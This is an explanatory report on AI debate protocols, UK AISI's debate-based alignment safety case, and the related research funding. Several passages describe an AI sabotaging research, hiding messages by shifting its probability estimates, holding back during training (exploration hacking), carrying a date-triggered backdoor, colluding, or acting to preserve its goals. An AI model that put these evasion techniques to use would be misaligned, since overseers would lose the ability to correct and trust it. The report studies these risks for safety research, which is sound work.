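In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Brown-Cohen is one of the four authors. Bob no longer estimates probabilities. He can object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses on the spot. Each round has three steps:

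1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Under the agreed rule, these answers must support her answer on the current claim.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the argument is. If the result is above a limit set in advance, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with odds that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that sub-claim.

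After the last round a human judges the remaining claim, and Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with an AI agent that does social science research. Alice has written a paper that relies on a statistical assumption, and everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them support it, but in fact there is no such majority.

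If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 claims are false. Even without knowing which claims are false, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance of finding a false one, slightly better than one in four. The sensitivity of the argument is the inverse of this chance, or about 4.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. One false claim among the 50 is enough to overturn the majority, so Bob may have only a one in 50 chance of finding it. The argument has a sensitivity of 50, so if the limit is 4, Bob objects and wins. The restriction seems reasonable, because when the evidence consists of fuzzy human judgements, an argument that fails if one of them is wrong isn't worth much.

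The savings multiply when the papers' own claims rest on further evidence. Suppose the debate has three rounds and each claim has 99 sub-claims:

| Alice's argument at each level | False sub-claims needed to mislead | Sensitivity | Sensitivity cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, 66 of 99 said to be true | 17 | about 4 | about 64 |
| Majority rule, 50 of 99 said to be true | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
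| All 99 must be true | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

The last figure, 99^3, is also the number of claims at the bottom of the tree, so when every claim in an argument must be true, the protocol does no better than checking them all. With a sensitivity of 4, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss proves she was wrong. After about 190 repetitions, a false answer has a 95% chance of being caught, and the human has judged about 190 claims.

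These figures assume a judge who makes no mistakes. If the judge erred at random in 1% of debates, an honest Alice would have about an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 190. One would then have to compare how often honest and dishonest provers lose, which takes more debates.

For rules other than majority voting, Li and colleagues use a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of sub-claims that could overturn the conclusion weighs at least 1 in total. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that meets this condition. In the example, he gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17. Any 17 of them then weigh 1, and all 66 weigh 66/17, or about 3.9. He picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight. Correcting Alice's false answers overturns the conclusion, so those answers weigh at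 least 1 in total, and Bob picks one of them with a probability of at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

This sensitivity equals the ρ in the corrected definition of stability, so the new protocol works for the same arguments as prover-estimator debate and rejects the same honest ones, including the proof behind a primality test. But Bob's job is much easier, because he only needs to understand how the argument fits together, without having to judge whether any part of it is true. He can also handle 99 sub-claims, which would require an impossibly large Bob under the earlier theorem.

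### Better guarantees and easier training

The earlier theorem gives an average-case guarantee. Alice does best by being right on nearly all questions drawn from the training distribution, but she could still get away with false answers to a few, and those could be the questions on which a false answer does the most harm. The new protocol has a worst-case guarantee, meaning that Bob can expose any false answer Alice gives. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in the prover-estimator paper that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary, but the new result shows that it isn't.

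The two protocols also have different kinds of equilibrium. Prover-estimator debate has a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits first. Bob's good strategy is built from hers, so he has to change it when she changes hers. In the new protocol, each player has a dominant strategy, one they can follow whatever the other does. Bob objects to fragile arguments and otherwise picks at random, and Alice does best by telling the truth.

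A Bob who knew where a lie was would do better to go straight to it than to pick at random. Repeating the debate removes most of this advantage, because a Bob who picks at random then also wins almost every time.

Li and colleagues write that training towards dominant strategies is "much more stable and tractable" in practice. They report no training runs, but the reasoning is simple. A debater with a dominant strategy can learn it from games against any opponent, because it is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. In a Stackelberg game, Bob's best strategy changes as Alice learns. The prover-estimator paper therefore recommends several training updates for Bob for every update to Alice, so that he can adapt to her current strategy before she changes it again. It also recommends taking Bob's probabilities from those that a language model assigns to its possible next words. The new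 protocol requires neither of these measures. Real models might not learn to calculate sensitivities and pick at random as instructed, but ordinary software could do both for them.

### A limit on every protocol of this kind

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better without a new kind of assumption. They treat human judgement as a black box, which one can question without seeing how it produces its answers. For an argument with d levels and a sensitivity of at least ρ at each, any protocol then needs on the order of ρ^d questions to tell a true claim from a false one.

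The proof holds even if Bob is honest, works together with the judge, and sees the entire tree of claims at the start. Suppose all the bottom claims are as Alice says and her conclusion is true. For any method of checking that asks m questions, there is another set of human answers that makes the conclusion false and differs only on questions the method rarely asks. The method's chance of accepting the conclusion therefore differs between the two cases by at most m/ρ^d. In the example where ρ^d is 64, six questions give a difference of at most about nine percentage points. Being right 90% of the time in both cases requires at least 52 questions.

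The count includes both Bob's questions and the judge's, so it measures the work of finding an error and not only the human's time. Doubly-efficient debate needs just one human judgement for such a tree, but only because Bob searches the whole tree himself.

In other proof systems, researchers have gained a great deal by using the code of the computation they want to check. Li and colleagues find it implausible that this could work for human judgement, since nobody can read the code that produces it. They leave open whether a milder assumption might be enough, or whether Bob might be able to exploit his ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

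*How to Avoid Debate* gives an example of what a stronger assumption makes possible. If the answers come from a database that has been extended so that its answers follow a simple kind of polynomial, a checker can verify a long computation with a single query. It is unknown whether anything about human judgement has such a simple form.

The same paper raises the question of why debate needs a second debater if arguments have to be stable anyway. In it, Chen, Kalai and Xi of MIT object that debate assumes two AIs of equal ability, one of which is truthful. They show that a single AI is enough if a computation's result survives a small share of wrong answers, which is a special case of low sensitivity. In their most efficient protocol for this case, the AI commits to all its answers in advance and the checker tests a few of them. If the result survives 10% wrong answers, the number of tests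 is some fixed multiple of ten, however long the computation is.

One answer is that the single-AI protocol needs the whole computation written as a circuit before checking starts, whereas in debate Alice can decide how to split a claim when she gets to it. It is hard to see who could write the circuit for a question such as whether a research paper is sound.

### How much the judge has to read

In February 2026, a few months before the sensitivity result, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked in *Debate is efficient with your time* how little of a debate the judge needs to read. They define debate query complexity as the minimum number of bits that a judge must read, across the question and transcript, to decide correctly.

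The judge needs to read very little of a debate to decide it. The judge's procedure for checking a debate can be written as a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes 20 bits if there are a million gates, and then three more bits to check that gate. For a question of n bits, a judge can settle everything that debate can efficiently decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n. If every bit of the question matters, the judge must read at least about log n bits.

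In the paper's example, a question of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, ignoring a constant factor. If the judge's procedure had a trillion gates, the method would need about 43 queries, which is still very few.

The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it does not address obfuscated arguments. A person may also need a long time to read one bit if that bit answers a hard question of judgement. The paper lists both issues as open, along with whether debates between real language models show the same scaling.

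### Winning honestly while slanting the evidence

All these theorems measure success by whether the answer is right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026), by Holland, Zhu and Xue of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, examines what else a debater can do while giving the right answer. In its example, Alice shows that a bridge is unsafe, but she picks the evidence that makes neglected maintenance look like the cause. The judge therefore also forms an opinion about the cause, which nobody debated.

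The mathematics has been worked out for the version of doubly-efficient debate that allows for noisy human judgement. The two debaters, Alice and Bob, both estimate the probability for each step from samples, so the rules have to tolerate small errors. Alice can use this tolerance to send a hidden message by shifting every estimate slightly up if some fact is true and slightly down if it is false.

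With the protocol's constants, a shift of just under 1/2,400 per step barely changes her chance of winning, even in the most favourable case. The information transmitted grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift, so a single step reveals almost nothing, but the message is fairly clear after about 2,400^2, or nearly six million, steps. That is a long debate, but these protocols are meant for long computations.

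As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues also let Bob object when Alice's reports lean in one direction on average over a window of recent steps. A window of 256 steps is enough to catch a shift of 1/2,400. An Alice who shifts her reports that much then wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least three in five. The check requires more work from the judge and catches only a steady lean. An Alice who alternated between high and low reports in a prearranged pattern would keep her average shift near zero and could still send the message.

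Holland and colleagues don't analyse prover-estimator debate, but its designers also list information hidden in the sub-claims as an unsolved problem.

### What experiments could not have shown

No experiment could have proved the lower bound, because it covers every protocol that treats human judgement as a black box. Seeing ten protocols fail would not prove that an eleventh must fail. Experiments cannot prove soundness either, because it is a claim about every strategy Alice could use, and trained debaters show only the strategies their training found.

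The OpenAI team already knew in 2020 that spot-checking is safe for an argument that fails only when many of its steps are wrong. With more time, they might well have added a rule against fragile arguments without theory, much as they added cross-examination. But they would not have known exactly where to set the limit, or that no cleverer rule of the same kind could do much better. A careful reader of transcripts could also notice slanted evidence without any theory.

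Only experiments can settle how often real questions have stable arguments, and they would have to be better than most so far. Irving wrote in reply to Barnes that scalable oversight experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes suggested using well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and asking whether they reach the right answer almost every time. Studies that instead look for a statistically significant gain over a baseline need many debates, which makes each one cheap and shallow.

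## The UK AI Security Institute's safety case and its argument for theory

A developer deciding whether a particular trained model is safe to use needs more than a theorem about debate, which describes a game. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else would have to be true for debate training to justify using the model. The paper, whose four authors all worked at UK AISI, takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Several AI companies have committed to writing safety cases or similar documents for more capable future models.

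Earlier sketches of AI safety cases relied mainly on test results, for example to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, whereas this one relies mainly on theory about training. Much of the evidence it needs doesn't exist yet, and Buhl and colleagues leave some of the spaces for evidence blank. They don't think anyone can currently make a strong argument of this kind.

### The system and the four claims

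In the sketch, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model to do AI research. One copy of the model talks to the developers and can't run code. Another copy, which most of the sketch is about, works in a datacentre with no outside connection. The developers send it a research question and let it work for about 12 hours, which replaces one or two weeks of human labour. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre.

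Buhl and colleagues concentrate on the danger that the model sabotages the research, for example by faking data or putting false claims in the paper. To rule this out, a developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play the debate game well, meaning that they are close to an equilibrium.
2. Debaters who play the game well give correct answers, except in a small share of cases.
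3. The share of wrong answers stays small while the company uses the model.
4. A model that is wrong this rarely can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

Buhl and colleagues had in mind prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished. A proof can show that its game has an equilibrium that models of realistic size could play. Developers can tell that training has settled when the rewards stop rising, but it is harder to show that it has settled at the equilibrium the proof describes. The best theoretical evidence in the sketch comes from games small enough to write out in a table, for which an equilibrium can be computed efficiently. Buhl and colleagues call this evidence weak because a debate between language models is far too large to write out that way.

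The institute sees the main threat as exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain behaviour during training so that training can't reinforce it. This works because reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model tries. Suppose Bob knows the flaw in one of Alice's arguments but never mentions it, because he doesn't want people to learn about that type of flaw. He would win more often if he spoke up, so the two are not at an equilibrium. But he never tries it, so he never gets the reward, and the training curve looks as flat as it would at an equilibrium. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models trained to hold back can resist reinforcement learning while performing normally on related tasks.

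The sketch therefore requires exploration guarantees, which are evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. Nobody knows how to get robust ones. Buhl and colleagues suggest several approaches:

- Sample a trusted model many times and keep its best attempt. With more training, the debater should do at least that well.
- Freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, she was probably already playing close to her best.
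- Look inside the network for signs that some small change in the training data would sharply raise the reward.

Sampling a trusted model can't reveal a strategy that only the stronger model could find, and training Bob further reveals little if Bob is holding back too. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect developers will need new methods for examining a model's internals. They still prefer this problem to detecting scheming directly, because asking whether a model could be earning more reward doesn't require a definition of scheming.

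When UK AISI posted the sketch on a forum, one commenter objected that it moves much of the difficulty into exploration hacking. A complete solution would have to make a model reveal anything it knows that people could verify, even a secret password it would never type by chance, which the commenter thought was almost as hard as alignment itself. They also expected debaters to keep improving with training, so developers might never see the rewards level off. The objection is strongest against a guarantee for every possible model. The commenter thought handling some cases, at some levels of capability, was very doable, and the sketch assumes a model that isn't extremely superhuman.

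### Whether the game rewards the truth

Developers need debate because they can't check the model's answers directly. The sketch therefore compares the answers with those of an imaginary computation called M, which writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge decide every branch. Running M would take far too much computation, but a proof can show that debaters at equilibrium give nearly the same answers as M. The theorems on prover-estimator debate later proved much of this for stable arguments. Proof alone can't settle whether M's answers are true, because that depends on people and on the subject.

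M could fail because of the form of the arguments. Researchers know some things through experience, such as which project is worth pursuing, and may be unable to defend them step by step. A liar can also use a word in different senses in different branches, as players in the OpenAI experiments did with "the iceberg". Cross-examination catches this trick and prover-estimator debate doesn't, so Buhl and colleagues hope someone will combine the two.

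The human judgements could also be wrong. Random errors should average out over many debates, but systematic errors will remain. Researchers can measure these by running trial debates in mathematics, where the right answers are known, but people may make different mistakes on questions with no known answer. The model that simulates the judges could also be inaccurate. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They left the evidence for stability blank, and gathering it will also require experiments on real questions.

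They limited the sketch to AI research partly because they expected people to be less biased there. A year later, three of the four were more pessimistic about human judgement in part of that field. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment research includes many tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what to conclude about a future model from an honesty test. Debate may not fix this, they write, because existing protocols can't properly combine pieces of evidence that share the same errors. This is a serious problem for the sketch because its proposed use includes alignment research.

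Irving described a partial remedy in the comments on UK AISI's research agenda. The protocol would allow for people being wrong on a small share of questions, without identifying which ones, and check whether that many errors could change the answer. Suppose a conclusion rests on 1,000 human judgements, and errors in ten particular ones would reverse it. A protocol that allows for 1% error would then return "uncertain" as its result. This would make the system safer but leave more questions unanswered.

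### Why a small error rate may not be enough

The third claim relies on training that continues while the model is in use. Every answer and action goes to debate, and the developers retrain the model on the results every k steps. If the model starts to drift, retraining should pull it back. Theory can bound the total harm in this setting. Suppose no single decision can do more than ρ of harm, the model makes T decisions, and it was wrong in a share ε′ of cases at the end of training. Leaving out constant factors, the bound is

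ρk√T + ρε′T.

The first part comes from adapting. It grows only tenfold when there are 100 times as many decisions, so its average per decision falls. The second part, the remaining errors, grows a hundredfold, so its average per decision stays the same. Experiments would have to show that retraining is frequent enough and works across many copies of the model. Buhl and colleagues also leave open what should count as one action.

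This is why the fourth claim is needed. It allows for a final error rate ε, slightly higher than ε′, and assumes the worst about every remaining error. The developer then has to show that sabotage takes at least Z bad actions and that the model won't take that many in one run.

Suppose a run has 10,000 actions and sabotage requires 50 bad ones. If the model's average rate of bad actions, ε, is 0.1%, it takes ten per run on average. If these occur at random, the chance of 50 or more in one run is less than one in a billion billion. But a model that could choose when to fail might behave perfectly in four runs out of five and take 50 bad actions in the fifth, and its average would still be ten. According to the UK AISI agenda, learning theory usually treats failures as random, whereas the worst case for safety is a model that controls them. Retraining helps only with the bad actions that debate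 catches.

The sketch adds a check on the finished paper. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper n times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every debate. If a false paper had a 50% chance of passing each debate, and the debates were independent, it would pass ten out of ten about once in 1,000 tries. If it exploited a weakness in the judge, it might pass all ten every time.

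A low error rate therefore has to come with some knowledge of how the errors are distributed. UK AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* assigns this problem to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Sampling won't find the rarest failures. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its failure rate before then would be close to zero. Anthropic has proposed measuring how much of a model's error is systematic and how much varies randomly. This would help with ordinary mistakes but could easily miss a trigger like this one.

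The worst-case guarantee of Li and colleagues' protocol removes one source of chosen errors, but errors can still come from imperfect training or the judge.

In the forum comments, one of the sketch's authors agreed that the fourth claim is the weakest, since the company might not keep to the set-up or the model might interfere with its own retraining. The author called this part a stop-gap, because the team ultimately wants a case for high-stakes uses, where even a few errors could be catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues say that the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope that careful use of earlier systems could help with the research needed to make those later systems safe.

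### The argument for leading with theory

The institute's case for theory has three premises, which Pfau (2025) presented together in the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*. Evidence from current models may be too weak to show that stronger ones are safe. Full formal verification may be too hard. Asymptotic guarantees, which describe what training achieves given enough resources, are a middle option between the two.

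Pfau supported the first premise by pointing out that test sets can't cover every case in advance. Irving gave 80,000 Hours the example of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. It had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions, but after further training on poetry it would readily write racist poems. Similarly, a Go program trained against a weak opponent of fixed strength picks up habits that lose to strong players. Irving worries that a model's behaviour could change in a similar way once people can no longer supervise it. Developers who make a mistake about capabilities get a weak model, notice and try again, but they might not get another chance after a serious mistake about alignment.

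Both examples are good reasons to distrust a model's clean record on today's tests. But they are themselves experimental results, and they reveal a kind of failure that could also affect stronger systems. Irving also lists three ways to learn about future models: theory, training models as close to the future ones as possible, and small experiments designed to reproduce an obstacle expected later. The premise therefore counts against relying on ordinary tests, but much less against well-designed experiments. Theory has a similar problem, since its assumptions must be checked to see whether they will hold for stronger models.

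The second premise is easier to accept. Pfau's example of full verification is a proof that a model will output only safe code, with no hidden backdoor, for any input. Even with much better tools for writing proofs, someone would first have to define "safe" precisely. Proving that a model's research papers are honest would require defining "honest", which is even harder. Resolution wrote in 2026 that even asymptotic guarantees exist only for some reinforcement learning algorithms, and that neural networks have none and it doesn't aim to prove any for them.

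That makes the third premise the most important. In the approach Pfau described, a theorem establishes that a debate is safe at equilibrium, and experimental data indicates that training has reached the equilibrium. The approach splits a vague question about safety into two clearer ones, but it has two weaknesses.

One is that "enough resources" can mean more than anyone has. Doubly-efficient debate, for example, requires a huge number of human judgements, possibly more than anyone could collect.

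The other problem is that evidence of convergence comes from experiments on neural networks, and such evidence is too weak according to the first premise. Developers would have to judge whether a very capable model is holding back, using methods they had tested on weaker models. In the institute's favour, this question is narrower than whether the model is safe, and developers could investigate it in the actual model during training rather than predict the behaviour of a model that doesn't exist yet.

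Resolution now describes a looser version of the plan, which is to prove guarantees under assumptions about training and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible, even if they never hold exactly. Experiments would then also need to test how useful a theorem is when its assumptions hold only approximately.

Buhl and colleagues hope that several independent but flawed arguments could together make a decent safety case. Bowkis and colleagues show that this is risky because different studies often share assumptions, methods and even the AI models that carried them out, so they can all be wrong for the same reason.

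The three premises show that a good safety case probably needs theory, but not that theory should come first. In the UK AISI agenda, guarantees would be only one part of a case. The best argument for starting with a theorem is that it helps experimenters decide what to measure. For example, they can test whether small errors in the sub-claims change the answer, which is a much more specific question than whether debate works.

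### The experiments the agenda asks for

The agenda warns that tasks on which people can easily supervise AI may also be unusually easy for oversight methods, and so hide the methods' failures. For example, if an expert judge can find any flaw in a few minutes, obfuscated arguments will never arise.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit. Its results cover ten known failures that researchers can measure with benchmarks or automated audits, and may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

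UK AISI proposes three types of experiment:

- **Sandwiching.** A person works with a model and tries to match someone with more expertise. The expert provides the right answers, so this is the type most exposed to the agenda's warning.
- **Testing an assumption.** Researchers argue from a safety case that a method will work on harder tasks, then test an assumption of that argument on tasks they can check. They don't need a superhuman task to do this.
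- **Red-teaming.** One team trains bad goals into a model, using any data and methods it likes within a limit on computing power. Another team applies the alignment method without knowing what the first team did. They then measure how much of the bad behaviour is left.

Testing an assumption uses theory the most, but the test is only as good as the argument connecting the assumption to stronger models. Red-teaming doesn't require a theorem, but it covers only the kinds of bad goals that the red team managed to give the model.

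The agenda's seven empirical problems mostly concern the first two claims of the safety case:

| Problem | Proposed work | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Debate effectiveness | Run debates with people or current models | The game works in practice |
| Examples of exploration hacking | Train models to hold back, then try to prevent it | Training reaches the equilibrium |
| Measuring exploration hacking | Compare a debater with a trusted model's best attempts, predict the gains from exploring, or train one player further | Training reaches the equilibrium |
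| Stability | Make small changes and see whether the answer changes | The game rewards the truth |
| Obfuscated arguments | Build a dataset to see whether they arise in AI debates | The game rewards the truth |
| Human input | Test different ways for people to judge sub-claims | The game rewards the truth |
| Unexploitable search | Make a model choose unpredictably among good answers | Small errors don't add up to sabotage |

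Unexploitable search deals with open-ended tasks, which have many acceptable answers. A model could always pick the answer that serves a hidden aim. For example, it could write code that will be easy to attack later. Each answer would still pass a debate about whether it is correct.

None of the seven directly tests whether retraining keeps a model honest in use, although the agenda lists this question among its wider open problems. UK AISI suggests using human participants, as OpenAI did in 2019, for protocols that current models can't carry out.

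The institute has also tested directly whether frontier models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants inside an AI lab (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). A test like this can expose a dangerous model, but finding no sabotage is weak evidence about a later model that is better at hiding what it does.

### Adversaria and Basinland

How much anyone needs a worst-case proof depends on what kind of problem alignment is. Irving described two possibilities in an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. The idea came from the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds that differ in which unproved mathematical assumptions are true.

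In Adversaria, alignment is a security problem. Capable systems exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, and a partial solution is dangerous because it makes people feel safe. Irving thinks this world requires a security mindset, more time, much deeper scientific understanding and tightly restricted deployment. Proofs are especially valuable here because a test covers only the attacks that somebody tried.

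In Basinland, alignment is hard, but nothing is working against the developers. Training has several basins of attraction, regions from which it tends towards the same kind of behaviour. If developers get a model close enough to a good basin, further training and help from other AIs can bring it the rest of the way. An engineering mindset suits this world. Developers find out what distinguishes good basins from bad ones, combine partial solutions and monitor the results. This favours experiments, because mistakes are more often survivable and developers can learn from each one.

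Irving doesn't know which world we live in, and thinks it may depend on how people train and deploy AI. Even if we live in Basinland, we may not know it. The talk recommends methods that would help in both worlds, and research into which one we live in.

An older note, Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*, gives a reason to study the worst case even if no system is hostile. A learner that trains on random paths through a tree of questions may almost never visit the small part where its mistakes matter. If a method fails under adversarial errors, the note recommends either finding an assumption that rules out the failure or distrusting the method.

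Irving nevertheless seems to hope for something closer to Basinland, where training tolerates some error and pulls a model towards good behaviour. In 2026, he told 80,000 Hours that if alignment requires hitting a very precise target, "we're not going to make it". In Basinland, a theorem about debate wouldn't have to cover every equilibrium, because a game with some dishonest equilibria could be acceptable if training reliably started near an honest one.

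Theorists would then have to explain how a model changes during training, as well as where it can settle. UK AISI writes that without an effective theory of training, developers are building AGI by trial and error and hoping to end up in the right place.

### If debate does not pan out

Charlie Steiner, who later questioned prover-estimator debate's assumptions about judges, commented on the UK AISI agenda that he didn't expect debate to work, but was glad the research led to problems worth solving for other reasons. Irving agreed that it was important that some of the ideas didn't depend on debate. Writing the safety case had made exploration hacking seem like a larger part of the alignment problem than he had thought, and he found this encouraging because exploration hacking might be tractable.

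The structure of the safety case supports this reply. Pfau suggested that replacing debate with another oversight method would leave the same sub-problems. Any method that relies on reinforcement learning has to deal with models that hold back, and any method with a residual error rate has to deal with errors that a model might choose. The proof that honest debaters win would be much less useful if debate were replaced.

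Steiner also thought the agenda left out problems involving ideas that may be too large to define before studying them. Systematic human error is one example, since every error is systematic in a detailed enough model of a person. Researchers would need safe ways to develop such ideas gradually or learn them from other systems. Irving's proposal to assume that a small share of judgements are wrong avoids the need to specify what causes the errors, but it still requires an assumption about how many there are.

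Another commenter on the UK AISI sketch doubted that two superhuman debaters would learn to explain difficult truths, and thought they would compete to manipulate the judge. One of the sketch's authors was also "pretty unsure" that honesty would win. The author thought splitting a debate into small claims would help, because a liar can lose on a single inconsistency and can't bury it among many other points. But the author wanted to see what happens in experiments once language models are better at debating.

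## Theory grants from the Alignment Project and the founding of Resolution

In July 2025, UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund that pays outside researchers to work on problems like those in the institute's own agenda. It started with more than £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which offered up to £5 million in computing credits. The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and awarded 60 projects grants of between £50,000 and £1 million each.

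### The problems it set on debate

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts the fund's research questions by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. Many of them concern debate. UK AISI explained that this reflects what its team had worked on, not a view that debate matters most.

Complexity theorists got the most detailed list of problems. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists ten on improving debate protocols, most of them about gaps in prover-estimator debate. One is whether Bob, the estimator, has to be as large as the theorem requires. Li and colleagues later avoided this question with a protocol in which Bob doesn't estimate anything. Another problem is how to restore counterarguments and cross-examination without allowing obfuscated arguments again. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob can object that an argument is fragile, but he still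 can't make counterarguments.

Some of the problems are about arguments that aren't fully stable. Most real arguments have at least one fragile step, such as working out what the question means. UK AISI expects accidental mistakes at such a step to do less harm than deliberate ones, and asks for a theorem that needs less stability because it only has to rule out deliberate mistakes. It also wants a definition of honesty that is weaker than being right. The existing theorems give no guarantees for questions that debate can't settle, so the debaters could give any answer. With a suitable definition, a protocol might still reward a model for giving its best guess.

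UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks learning theorists whether theory can detect that training has got stuck away from the equilibrium, and whether any learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts a model) guarantees honest debaters. It also asks whether a "selective" debate could decline unsafe questions and still be useful. One hypothesis is that each new consistency rule removes false arguments faster than true ones, which would make lying harder as the rules accumulate.

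UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* raises the problem that training can change a debater's goals in response to what it says, whereas a persuader's goals stay fixed in most economic models. A debater that knows its goals can change may argue in whatever way keeps them intact. UK AISI also asks how independent two AIs must be for a protocol to work, since debaters that collude would defeat the purpose of having two.

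### What the grants have produced so far

UK AISI announced the awards without giving individual sums or dividing the projects into theory and experiment. It described three of them:

- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI systems.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose results should be easier to predict.
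- LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

LawZero's project is the closest to debate, but it trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, whereas a critic in a debate is trained to win. Awardees' institutions have described a few other projects, none of them about debate. For example, Ben Van Roy is developing a mathematical model of how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

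Four papers from 2026 acknowledge support from the fund. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* is experimental, but it isn't about debate. *How to Avoid Debate*, which replaces the two debaters with a single AI, is pure theory. Yael Kalai, one of its three authors, has since co-written two more papers on checking a single AI, one of which is also pure theory, while the other adds a small experiment. The published work closest to debate is almost all theory, and none of it involves training debaters.

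A single-AI proof has a clear advantage over debate because the AI can't prove a false answer, whatever its goals are and however badly training goes. Bad training may leave it unable to prove true answers. Debate catches a false answer only if training has taught the critic to expose it. The single-AI method still requires a fully specified computation that tolerates some wrong answers.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make such proofs cheaper with an idea much like cross-examination, in which debaters questioned a saved copy of their opponent. Here the checker rewinds the AI:

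1. The AI carries out the computation and prepares a complete record of it, including the answer it says a human would give to each question along the way.
2. The checker asks for one entry in the record.
3. The checker restores the AI to its state before that question and asks for another entry. The AI doesn't remember the earlier question, so it can't adjust its story.
4. After enough entries, the checker tests whether they fit together and puts a few of the questions to the human.

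If a false conclusion requires at least 31% of the human answers to be wrong, 76 random checks will all miss the wrong answers less than once in a trillion tries. The guarantee fails if the AI can keep notes somewhere the checker doesn't rewind.

The experiment reuses the judge from the 2018 MNIST debates. The computation runs this judge on many random sets of six pixels from one image and takes a majority vote. With about 67 million sets, the checker had to consult the judge only 80 times. But Guan and colleagues chose images on which the vote wasn't close, and they point out that the checker could have estimated such a majority from about as many samples without an AI's help. The prover was also an ordinary program, not a trained model. The experiment therefore measures how much work the protocol takes but doesn't show whether useful tasks are robust enough for it.

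*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) considers an AI that works for a long time and consults people or databases as it goes. After each step, the AI updates a short proof that everything so far is correct. In one version, the checker keeps a secret key that hides which answers it will test, since an AI that knew could falsify the others. In the other version, every source digitally signs its answers, so anyone can check the proof without asking the sources again. Unlike the first version, this one works even when the result depends on a single answer.

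Signatures are less useful for the problem that debate addresses. They prove who gave an answer, but not that the answer was right. If the source is a person, that person must also have answered every question the computation used, so the method does not reduce the amount of human judgement needed. A model that predicts human answers could sign its predictions instead, but someone would then have to trust the model.

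Much of the recent theory about debate itself had other funders. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation in San Francisco, paid for part of Li and colleagues' work through a grant to the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson. One author on Lechner and colleagues' paper has support from both Coefficient Giving and ARIA, a British government research agency that belongs to the Alignment Project's coalition. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026), funded by ARIA and the Ethereum Foundation, establishes a limit on privacy that also applies to debate. A drug company might want to prove that a secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests, but asking for a test means handing over the molecule. Chiesa and colleagues prove that for some computations of this kind, no protocol can both convince the checker and keep the secret.

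The Alignment Project asked for better debate protocols, but the most relevant results it has funded so far do not use a second debater. That is a reasonable return on open-ended theory grants, though it represents no progress on most of the ten problems.

UK AISI had planned a second round for summer 2026. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely that year, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

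### From the institute to Resolution

By then, several people behind the fund had left. In June 2026, Irving, Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts of the institute's alignment team joined researchers from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment, to found a non-profit called Sequent, which they soon renamed Resolution. Another founder is Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post in mathematics to lead research at Timaeus. More of the institute's team joined later. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

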